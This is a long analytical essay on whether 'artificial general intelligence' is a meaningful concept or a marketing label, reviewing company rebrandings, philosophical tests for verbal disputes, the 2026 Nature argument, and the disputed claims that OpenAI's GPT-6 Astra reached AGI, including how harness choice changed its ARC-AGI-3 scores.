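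Clearer definitions can also mislead the public, as the AI researcher Andrew Ng warns in *The Easiest Way to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence*. He recalls a robot that recognised itself in a mirror. This met one precise definition of self-awareness, and excited news reports called the robot self-aware, although most readers understood the term to mean far more. Ng fears the same could happen with AGI, because a company can always reach it sooner by choosing a less demanding definition. Naming the test in small print would not prevent this if the headline still used the term "AGI". A company could avoid the confusion by announcing the result itself, for example that its system beat the median adult on nine faculties out of ten and failed on memory.

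## The view that the dispute is about branding

Some critics think people argue over the term AGI mostly because it attracts attention. A headline about AGI draws more readers than one about a system with nine faculties out of ten. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the heads of two leading AI companies have all called AGI a marketing term or slogan, but they do not all mean the same thing. A critic may mean that companies use the label to raise money and attract attention, that the label has no content, or that the outcome of the dispute does not matter.

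These claims do not depend on one another. The word "organic" helps sell vegetables, but it also has a detailed legal definition in the European Union, so a label can be good marketing and still mean something. Even if "AGI" meant nothing, the people arguing over it might still have a serious disagreement that they had described badly.

### Raising money with a word

The argument that companies use the label for gain assumes that they attract investment, staff and customers when people believe AGI is near, and that they choose when to use the word, and in what sense, with that benefit in mind. If both assumptions are true, a company's announcement of AGI is poor evidence of what its systems can do.

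There is good evidence for the benefit. In *AI Generated Business*, the journalist Brian Merchant recalls that OpenAI had no business model before it released the image generator DALL-E and then ChatGPT. Its leaders expected to build AGI and thought profits would follow. An audience laughed when Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, explained this. He admitted it sounded like an episode of the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, but said he really believed it. Altman may well have been sincere, but a promise can raise money whether or not the person making it believes it.

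The sums have since grown, with Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon alone due to spend nearly $400 billion on AI in 2025, according to *‘It’s missing something’* (2025). In the same article the computer scientist David Bader urged people to separate genuine advances from "marketing narratives designed to attract talent and investment". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that the valuations of AI companies may partly rest on promises to deliver AGI. The valuation of a company that never announced AGI might therefore fall sharply.

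The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender make a broader accusation in *The Myth of AGI* (2025). They argue that definitions of AGI vary mainly to suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it, and that the promise of AGI helps those people to "avoid accountability". They cite Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said that nobody should worry about the emissions from running AI because AGI would solve climate change. Here a promise about a future machine serves as an excuse for present harm. Their example of Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, is less convincing. He suggested that the state could use AI to deal with traffic and homelessness, but he was talking about AI in general. His remark shows that people expect too much of the technology, but not that the label "AGI" is to blame.

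The premise that companies choose their words for gain is harder to prove, because a company that changes its language may also have changed its views. The changes in companies' language in 2025 and 2026 are the best evidence available.

### The companies change labels, and OpenAI changes back

In April 2025 Schmidt said that AGI would arrive within three to five years. By August, according to Fortune (2025), he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Fortune also reported that Andrew Ng and David Sacks, the US government's adviser on AI, had called AGI "overhyped". In December Hayden Field of The Verge described a general retreat from the term in *It's the great AGI rebrand* (2025). Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, had dismissed companies' own claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said he disliked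 the term and had "always thought of it as a marketing term".

The companies needed something else to call their goal:

| Company | Label | Date | What the company says about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Powerful AI | October 2024 | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and able to work on a task for weeks |
| OpenAI | Superintelligence | June 2025 | The company is "a superintelligence research company" |
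| Meta | Personal superintelligence | July 2025 | Helps people to achieve their own goals and be better friends |
| Microsoft | Humanist superintelligence | November 2025 | Always works for people, and does not have unlimited autonomy |
| Amazon | Useful general intelligence | By December 2025 | "AI that makes us smarter and gives us more agency" |

The companies' descriptions suggest that the new terms differ in meaning from AGI, though Field thinks they still mean essentially the same thing. OpenAI's Charter requires AGI to be highly autonomous, while Microsoft's label is meant to exclude systems with too much autonomy. Testers could check much of Anthropic's demanding description, since Amodei says that powerful AI would prove unsolved theorems and work at 10 to 100 times human speed. Nobody could show that a system had failed to meet Meta's or Amazon's description, because both describe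 how customers will benefit and set no level of ability. The charge of branding therefore fits some of the new labels much better than it fits "AGI".

Field gives several reasons for the retreat. The term had become harder to define as AI improved, and it had become frightening after the companies themselves spent years warning that the technology might destroy everything. At OpenAI it also had legal consequences, because a contract with Microsoft tied some of Microsoft's rights to the arrival of AGI. Foundation Capital's *Narrative power in the AI era* concludes that the vagueness that had helped sell the idea became "a contractual liability", which OpenAI avoided by talking about superintelligence.

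Altman's remarks about AGI changed over several years. In a 2024 interview he said he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time", Scientific American reported. When OpenAI released its o1 model later that year, he called AGI a "less useful term", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AGI is becoming a "less useful term"*. In August 2025 he said it was "not a super useful term". He has also suggested that AGI may already have "whooshed by".

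OpenAI's 2026 principles had played AGI down, but in September of that year Greg Brockman ended a briefing on Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era." A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this to mean that AGI has become a marketing term. Altman had recently called it "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, as Information Age reported that month. Whatever the two men intended, their remarks allowed OpenAI to benefit from the word without making a claim that a test could refute.

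These events support the first branding claim, at least for OpenAI. The company dropped the word while it was legally awkward and used it again once it no longer was. But the claim covers only how companies use the term. The term's inventors had little to gain from it. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase". Wang admitted that AGI was a brand when he wrote that an old dream needed a new one, but it was the brand of an unfashionable research group with hardly any investors to impress.

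The name "artificial intelligence" was itself partly a branding choice. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that some of the founders at the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop wanted to call the field "complex information processing". She suggests that people might be slower to see machines as human, or to fear an apocalypse, if AGI had a name like "advanced complex information processing".

### Whether the label has any content

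Li and Gopnik both say that AGI is a matter of marketing, but for different reasons. In *The Godmother of AI on jobs, robots & why world models are next* (Lenny's Podcast, 2025), Li said she entered the field to find out whether machines could think and do things as humans can. She argued that this was already the goal of AI, so she does not know how AGI differs from it. If Turing were alive and were asked to contrast the two, she said, he might shrug and answer that he had asked the same question in the 1940s. She concluded that AGI is "more a marketing term than a scientific term".

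Her premises are that AI has always aimed at human-like thought and action, and that "AGI" names the same aim. If both are true, the term is redundant but still meaningful, just as "unmarried man" is meaningful even though English also has "bachelor". The founders of AGI research would have accepted most of this, but they wanted a word for the people who still pursued that aim.

Li also described how the word "AI" went in and out of fashion. Around 2015 and 2016, some technology companies avoided it because they were unsure whether it was "a dirty word", and she encouraged them to use it. From about 2017, companies began to call themselves AI companies. So businesses also dropped and adopted "AI" for reasons of image, but Li still considers it the name of a serious scientific question. By the same reasoning, the fashion for "AGI" in company announcements does not show that the term is unscientific.

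Gopnik's argument is more radical. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she told Scientific American. Different problems require different abilities, and some of these conflict. Young children learn quickly and flexibly because their minds are still changing fast, but for the same reason they are poor long-term planners. No single kind of intelligence can do everything, so in her view AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan".

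Gopnik's point is a good argument against definitions of AGI that demand top performance in every ability at once, and against treating one total score as the amount of intelligence in a system. But a definition that asks for adequate ability at many tasks can allow for trade-offs between them. A decathlon is a meaningful test even though the muscle a decathlete builds for the shot put slows her down in the 1,500 metres, and specialists can beat her in every event.

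The writer Robin Sloan argued in January 2026 that "General" is the key word in "artificial general intelligence" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Engineers trained each earlier landmark system, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, for one purpose. Language models also had a single training task, predicting text, but learned to respond to a very wide range of requests. This difference can be tested, for example by asking each system to translate a letter. "General" therefore has some content, even if nobody has agreed how general a system has to be.

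### A good direction from far away

Some people who now find the term useless think it used to be useful. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to the destination of a drive to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. If a driver leaving New York says she is going to the Bay Area, her passengers know roughly which way to head. At Fairfield, about forty miles short of San Francisco, the road divides, and she has to say whether she means San Francisco or San Jose. Her passengers, who all agree on where the car is, might also start to argue about whether they have already arrived, since the usual list of nine Bay Area counties includes the one around Fairfield.

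Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes a similar point. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AI systems were narrow and still far from all of these ideas, it did not matter which one a speaker meant, because they all lay in the same direction. People could also assume that AI would improve evenly, perhaps from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, and so meet all the definitions at about the same time. Instead it has improved unevenly, so two people who say "AGI" today may mean very different machines.

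This explains how Altman could, without being cynical, find the term less useful as his company's models improved. It also weakens the argument that the term is empty because it is vague. "The Bay Area" still has a meaning when the car reaches Fairfield, but the driver now needs a more specific destination. Drivers have a map, though, whereas nobody knows how far apart the various meanings of AGI are, or whether a system that meets one is close to meeting the others. Toner recommends "superintelligence" for people who need a word for AI far beyond today's, because it is still distant enough to indicate a direction. If she is right about AGI, that word will also become vague as AI gets closer to it.

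### Whether anything happens when AGI arrives

The remaining branding claim is that nothing important depends on the dispute. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, comes close to saying this in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. He finds language models useful for jobs such as summarising data and writing code. But he thinks attempts to measure their general ability do not make clear what people can use them for, and he does not think it matters "whether or not they're artificially generally intelligent". The article suggests that the cost of each task may matter far more. When o3 took the first version of the ARC-AGI test, each puzzle cost about $30 in an efficient mode and up to about $3,000 in a less efficient one. A business deciding whether to use the model would want to know the price as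 well as the score.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A milestone is worth watching for if people can tell when someone has reached it and if large effects follow at once. The first atomic bomb met both conditions.
2. Nobody can observe the arrival of AGI in this way, because no level of ability stands out from the levels just below it.
3. No large effect follows at once, because a technology changes the economy only as people adopt it, and that takes decades.
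4. So a company's declaration that it has built AGI gives businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

To support the second premise, Narayanan and Kapoor divide definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a fault in each. Some definitions refer to effects on the world, such as OpenAI's Charter, which refers to economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such effects important, but say that laboratory tests of a system cannot predict them. Whether AI can replace a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. Other definitions refer to what happens inside the system, such as real understanding, which is hard to observe. The most common kind refers to test scores, and they object that developers then build systems that score well but may not be useful elsewhere.

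The third premise relies on history. Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to spread, because firms had to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%. Workers also adapt when machines make a task cheap, by moving to tasks that machines do not yet do. A system that outperforms humans at most of today's paid work may therefore not do so once that work has changed.

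The argument also applies to dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what people allow it to do. A system that can write flawless code gains power when someone gives it the password to a company's bank account. They think people can withhold power from a system at any level of capability, so no test score marks the point at which humans lose control.

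One reply is that a threshold can be useful even if nothing changes at the moment someone crosses it. A voting age of eighteen is useful, for example, even though nobody becomes wiser on their eighteenth birthday. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that age is easy to check and AGI is not. That answer works against vague definitions but not explicit ones, since anyone can check whether a system has beaten the median adult on ten named tests. The remaining disagreement is about whether such scores predict anything businesses or governments care about, which researchers can investigate.

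The argument from history is also weaker for AI than for electricity. Dynamos could not redesign a factory to use electric motors, whereas an AI system that writes software and trains staff might help firms adopt AI. This could shorten the delay without removing it, because laws and habits would still take time to change. Critics can therefore accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about the past and still reasonably doubt the forecast that AI will take decades to spread.

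Narayanan and Kapoor mention one important exception. If AI systems could greatly speed up the research that produces their successors, some effects might be sudden after all, and Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning of this. They point out that definitions of AGI do not capture this ability, since a system could be AGI without having it, or have it without being AGI. They think it doesn't matter whether a system deserves the name, but that some of its particular abilities may matter a good deal.

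Declaring that AGI has been achieved can also have effects, whatever the model can do. If share prices depend partly on the promise of AGI, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, an announcement that investors believe can change those prices even if the model is no better than last month's. Narayanan and Kapoor can still say that investors should ignore the announcement.

### Banning the word

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a way to find out how much of an argument is about a word. His paper *Verbal Disputes* (2011) begins with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. James's friends argued fiercely about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside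 it and behind it. The friends agreed about how the man and the squirrel moved, so once they separated the two meanings they had nothing left to argue about.

In Chalmers's test, the two sides stop using the disputed word and try to state a disagreement without it, which must be part of their original dispute. The dispute was verbal if they cannot find one. Any disagreement they do find is substantive, and they can repeat the test on any suspicious word in the new sentence. For AGI, the ban has to include close substitutes such as "human-level AI", or the two sides will continue the same dispute using a different term.

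For example, two researchers whom Musser interviewed disagree about whether AGI already exists. Agüera y Arcas says "We got AGI when we started to have language." He argues that a model that learns to predict text has to pick up a great deal about the world, and people can then ask it to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, another pioneer of AGI research, says that today's machines do not qualify. In his view, a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person and would learn better from far less reading. If they stopped using the term "AGI", Agüera y Arcas would say that the models can attempt almost any request, and Bach would say that the models needed most of the internet to learn how. Both claims can be true, so this part of their dispute would disappear. They might still disagree about whether such inefficient learners will eventually reach a limit, which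 neither claim settles.

An invented case shows more of what people can still disagree about without the word "AGI". Ines and Paul are partners in an accountancy firm that has bought an AI system. Ines calls it AGI, and Paul says that is absurd. A colleague bans the word and asks them five questions instead.

| Question | Ines | Paul | Their disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it do many kinds of work that nobody specifically built it for? | Yes | Yes | Vanishes |
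| Is it better than the best human expert in every field? | No | No | Vanishes |
| After six months with a client, will it make fewer mistakes on that client's accounts, without retraining by its developer? | Yes | No | Survives |
| Can it complete 1,000 ordinary tax returns, with nobody checking, and make no serious error? | Yes | No | Survives |
| Will the firm employ fewer accountants in three years because of it? | Yes | No | Survives |

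The first two answers show that Ines used "AGI" to mean breadth and Paul used it to mean superiority to every expert, and they agree about both. Their other disagreements require different evidence.

Whether a system learns on the job is a question about the system itself, and the partners can answer it by comparing its errors in the first month and the sixth. Narayanan and Kapoor explained in 2025 why a system built like o3 would fail this test. It might work out how to do an unfamiliar task with one user's help, but unless its developer retrained it, the next user would have to give the same help again.

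The partners can also test reliability by having an accountant check the returns before they go out. People who try a model on different kinds of work may form different impressions of its reliability. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that o3 coped with tasks in which mistakes mattered little, but not with those in which it had to operate independently. Someone who used it to draft letters could therefore think it far more capable than someone who wanted it to file returns would.

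The effect on jobs depends on much more than the system. If cheaper tax returns bring in enough new clients, the firm might employ as many accountants as before. Ines and Paul could agree about every test result and still disagree about the effect on jobs, so people should not argue about jobs by arguing about whether a system is AGI.

People can also disagree about why a system falls short. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd discusses the view that models already have enough raw intelligence and lack only the right scaffolding, the software that turns a model into an agent able to carry out a job. He replies that some of the gaps seem to be in the models' skills. People could still disagree about this if the term "AGI" were banned, and engineers can test it by giving the same model better software and seeing which failures remain.

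Toner in effect recommends the ban for everyone. She asks people who expect AGI to change the world to name the development they think will do it. Her suggestions include AI that fully automates AI research, AI that adapts as well as humans do, AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, and AI that is conscious. A government would need to respond to each differently, and one could happen without the others.

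Chalmers accepts that a dispute this test shows to be verbal can still matter in practice, when the law or public opinion attaches consequences to a word. Suppose Ines and Paul's contract doubles their licence fee once the system "becomes AGI". They and the supplier could agree about everything in the table and still have an expensive dispute about what the contract means. Banning the word would help them see that they disagree about the contract and not the machine, but a court would still have to interpret the contract.

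### How to tell whether a definition serves its author

Someone with a stake in the dispute can still be right, as Aguilera Briones allows. Hanna and Bender's essay recommends their own book, *The AI Con*, but that is no reason to dismiss what they say about AGI. To show that an author's interests shaped a definition, a critic has to do more than show that those interests exist.

Self-interest is a likely explanation when a company changes its definition just after a contract or funding round gives it a reason to, and no new test result or argument has appeared. OpenAI moved away from the term and later returned to it, which fits this pattern. But Meta, Amazon and Anthropic also moved to other labels, and they had no such contract with Microsoft. Li and Toner criticised the term without a company's AGI claim to protect. The contract may therefore explain some of OpenAI's behaviour, but the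 wider move away from the term needs another explanation, such as public fear or the uneven progress that Toner describes.

Private documents can be stronger evidence, because they may show a company using one definition with its partners and another in public. Hanna and Bender cite a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to $100 billion in profit, a condition nobody could have guessed from the Charter. It would also be evidence if a company called its own model AGI but denied the name to a rival's model with the same scores, because the definition would not explain the difference.

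It is harder to fit a definition of AGI to one's interests if the criteria are written down before the results are known. The consultancy Forrester published its criteria in August 2025 and applied them a year later. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester accuses Gary Marcus of not keeping to his. Marcus helped Hendrycks and colleagues develop their definition, but later argued from the ten requirements of a bet, several of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence. If the accusation is fair, Marcus raised the threshold, which would protect his reputation as a sceptic, just as lowering it would help a company's sales. Marcus could reply that the terms of a bet need not be a definition. Forrester did not adjust its own criteria to fit the new models, since it wrote them a year earlier, but they may still have been too lenient. Forrester also sells advice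 about AI, which gives it its own reasons to announce that AGI has arrived.

Companies can also benefit from scepticism about AGI. Nadella told investors in 2025 that he did not expect AGI, as defined in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, to be achieved soon. The original version of that contract let Microsoft use OpenAI's technology only until AGI arrived, so Microsoft stood to benefit from a late date, just as a company looking for investors might benefit from an early one.

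## How the claims of 2026 that AGI had arrived fare under different definitions

Two groups with little in common said in 2026 that AGI existed. Four academics from the University of California San Diego argued for it in the journal Nature in February, naming a standard and defending it. The executives Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang announced it in September, when OpenAI released a new model, without naming or defending a standard. Both claims met strong opposition, often from people who accepted the same test results.

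### The argument in Nature

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They concede that any exact threshold is "inevitably arbitrary" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). But they think people can recognise clear cases without one, such as that humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

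The system must have breadth (ability in several fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each). Erika Johnson, who described the argument for the university, says the system need not be perfect, master every task, think like a human or exceed human ability.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. A system reaches the lowest by holding an adequate conversation. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person. The second tier, expert performance, requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues judge that models had already reached the first two tiers, and they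 don't insist on the third because few humans reach it.

The step from this evidence to general intelligence is an inference to the best explanation. People infer that a colleague understands accounting from what she says and does, without looking inside her head, because understanding explains her behaviour better than luck would. Chen and colleagues want people to reason about machines in the same way.

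Tim Maudlin, one of the philosophers who replied on Daily Nous, objected that such an inference depends on what else one knows. A shopper can normally tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but not if she knows that people have been making convincing copies. Similarly, a correct answer to a hard question is weaker evidence that a student understands the topic if the student may have a phone. Suppose that a student who understands the topic has a 90% chance of answering correctly, and one who does not has a 1% chance. A correct answer is then 90 times as likely from the first student as from the second. If a phone raises the second student's chance to 60%, a correct answer is only 1.5 times as likely from the first, so it is weak evidence of understanding. Maudlin thinks the fact that engineers built the machine weakens the inference in the same way.

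Researchers can test part of this objection with new problems. A phone is little help with a question nobody has written about, so success on such questions is better evidence than success in exams. But Maudlin also says that a large enough table of stored answers could match any typed conversation without being intelligent, so good output alone would never convince him. Legg and Hutter do not care whether an agent uses such a table, so they and Maudlin could agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about what intelligence is.

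Vannacci (2026) makes a related argument in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in Nature. Nobody fully understands how the human mind works, whereas engineers know that a language model works by predicting text. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain the model's behaviour, so there is no need to infer intelligence. To establish AGI, somebody would have to find behaviour that the mechanism could not fully explain.

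That condition is hard to accept. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent. Knowing that a model predicts text also explains less than Vannacci suggests, because an engineer can't predict from it which problems the model will solve. Leon Bergen, one of the four academics, admits that "we do not understand why we were successful".

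Another letter in Nature, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, warns that a model may do well on tests of behaviour by matching patterns, even when it cannot reason about causes. Unfamiliar tasks whose rules the model has to discover are a better check on this than exams.

### Objections that depend on the definition

Chen and colleagues also answer objections about what language models lack. Several of the philosophers on Daily Nous found the answers too quick.

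| What models are said to lack | Answer in Nature | Reply from a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | People also have false memories and biases | Elisa Freschi: models make different kinds of mistake |
| A body | Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence | Will Conner: Hawking still had a body and acted on his own initiative |
| Goals of their own | An oracle that only answers questions could be intelligent | Conner: general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations |
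| Efficient learning | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year | Freschi: a child seems to recognise patterns, while a model needs a huge amount of data |
| A model of the world | It is enough to predict what would happen if circumstances differed | Ali Hasan: this conflicts with John Searle's argument about understanding, which the academics do not address |

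Most of these exchanges are about what a definition of AGI should require. Chollet would reject the answer about chess masters, because he defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. The oracle could meet the standard in Nature but not the one in OpenAI's Charter, which requires a high degree of autonomy. Experiments can measure how much data a model needs or how often it acts unprompted, but they can't settle whether those facts should count against it.

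Daniel Story noticed that the academics define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, but then treat it as human-centred bias to require tasks that involve movement. They could reply that their definition covers only "almost all" cognitive tasks, but they would then have to say how many exceptions they allow, which is difficult because they refuse to set an exact threshold. Kenny Easwaran pointed out that they also assume humans have general intelligence. The academics call the opposite view coherent but set it aside. Gopnik, who thinks general intelligence does not exist, would therefore reject their argument at the first step.

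*Turing cycles* (2026) questions the academics' move from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Many people now expect AGI to do most jobs or to surpass every expert, and they would take the conclusion to mean much more than the evidence supports. The academics make a good case that language models have broad ability at a high level. They have not shown that the models can do most people's work, and their definition doesn't require it.

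### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman was less definite when he presented GPT-6 Astra to reporters on 3 September. Siegler reports that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might later date its creation to about this time, and perhaps to this model. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Leaving the decision to users resembles the view that common judgement settles the matter, although Brockman welcomed people to the AGI era before they had made that judgement.

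He came closer to naming a criterion in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all". He cares whether a system behaves like something that can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs, not whether it keeps its memories inside the model or in written notes.

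That could become a test if Brockman said how much a system has to learn and for how long it must remember. In ARC Prize's games, for example, Astra invented a compact notation for recording rules and plans, but discarded it afterwards and could not build on it from one task to the next, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on why people still hesitate to call the model AGI. This limitation will matter to someone who wants to work with the system for a year, though it may not matter to someone who only wants help with today's problem.

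Huang was blunter, writing on X on 6 September that AGI had arrived and giving Astra as the reason. He had already declared its arrival in March, based on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026). According to the Chinese commentator Wu Jiangfeng (吴绛枫, 2026) in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, Huang used a third standard in 2024, when he said that AGI might arrive within five years if it meant passing almost any exam designed for humans. AGI cannot have existed in March and then arrived in September unless Huang changed what he meant by it.

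TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Huang's post also promised 400,000 more of the processors that Nvidia sells. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. Investors do not seem to have treated Huang's words as news, since *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) set out to explain why they did not care.

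Some critics quickly denied Huang's claim. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute in Sydney, told Information Age he was confident that someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. Such a failure would refute the claim under Chollet's criterion about tasks that are easy for humans but hard for AI, but not under the standard in Nature, which allows for gaps. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) also warns against inferring from a single failure that a model completely lacks an ability, because abilities come in degrees and vary among people too.

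Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, gave a different reason for not believing that Astra is AGI. She said there is no stable definition to judge it by. Her premise counts as much against a confident denial as against Brockman's and Huang's confidence, because without a definition the claim is unsettled rather than false.

### Comparing Astra with older proposals

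Since neither executive had named a test, the AGI Society assessed Astra against tests others had proposed. These included Turing's imitation game, Wozniak's coffee test, Nilsson's employment test and DeepMind's levels. The society found that none of the tests was generally accepted, and nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the abilities they covered. The only evidence available for the imitation game came from earlier GPT models, as it did for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers cannot explain.

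The available scores varied widely. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematical problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office procedures. Scores on different tests are not comparable, since one test may have harder questions than another. But Wu plausibly infers from the pattern that Astra does best when the rules are clear and somebody can check the answer.

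The society also warned against crediting one model with another's results. Within days of the claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the society wrote. OpenAI said that an unreleased model more capable than Astra had produced it, and that Astra had helped formalise and verify it. If AGI means a single system with many abilities, a company can't show that it has AGI by combining the achievements of several systems.

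### Two scores for the same model

Brockman emphasized Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the gap between the two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it selects as it plays and loses the rest of its reasoning between requests. OpenAI's adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations so that they still fit in the context window. The adapter raised the score more than letting the model reason for longer did. Even with its adjustable reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points more than its best result with the standard harness.

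Both scores are real, but people misused them. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many reports, including some of its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model. The older model had used the standard harness, so the fair comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. TNW also mentions that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had previously scored only 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built. If clearing the games were enough for AGI, Opus 5 with the right software would have qualified too.

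It is unclear which set-up is fairer to the machine. The people who played the games had no scratch pad or programming tools, but they kept their memories from one move to the next, and the adapter gives a model something similar. ARC Prize treats one score as a comparison of models on equal terms and the other as a measure of what a model can do with its maker's software. It adds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, a requirement Astra did not meet in September.

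The comparison with people was more impressive than the headline score. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median excludes people who gave up, so it was if anything a higher standard than a typical player would meet. The result is also some evidence against the idea that models can only match familiar patterns, since Astra had to discover the rules of each game and plan with them.

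Even so, ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Counting actions also measures only how quickly Astra learned each game, not how much training it needed beforehand.

Other companies soon reached similar scores. By 17 November, ARC Prize's results included six entries above 96%, from three companies. OpenAI's GPT-6.2, which includes a new version of Astra, scored 100%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%. The list gives the original Astra 99.95%, so the newer scores may also come from the more favourable set-up. In the spring, the best models had scored less than 1%. Such a fast rise is good evidence of rapid progress, but the benchmark can no longer distinguish the strongest systems.

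### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Forrester quotes Gary Marcus's reply that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, from December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, had agreed on a more demanding list of ten tasks. Brundage bet that AI would be able to do eight of them by the end of 2027, staking $20,000 for charity against Marcus's $2,000.

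They describe four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as requiring experts, and four as testing the limits of the most proficient humans. Going by the order of their list, the groups are:

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film and explain its plot; do the same for a new novel; write an accurate and engaging short biography; learn almost any new video game within a few hours.
- **Experts:** write a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
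- **The most proficient humans:** with little or no human help, write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, or make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize; convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Someone who could do everything in the first two groups would complete only six tasks. To reach the threshold of eight, a system must also do at least two things that almost no human can. The test is therefore a poor definition of human-level ability, though Marcus and Brundage did not quite offer it as one. They agreed that success would be "strong evidence" for the G in AGI, but a system that fails may still be general.

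On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, but wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He suspected that Astra would struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world. However, the bet's judges do not have to wait for somebody to attempt each task. They can decide that a task is feasible with modest resources, which the terms suggest might be a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

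Evidence on some of the tasks has become much stronger. ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the video game task, though its games are far simpler than most commercial ones. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November AI helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Few people would deny that this is a discovery of the highest calibre. But the article notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, so the judges would have to decide whether that counts as "little or no human involvement". The proof also shows that AI can write checkable mathematics on a large scale, but the bet's last task requires a system to translate 20 existing papers from different areas and get all 20 right.

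### Verdicts under six definitions

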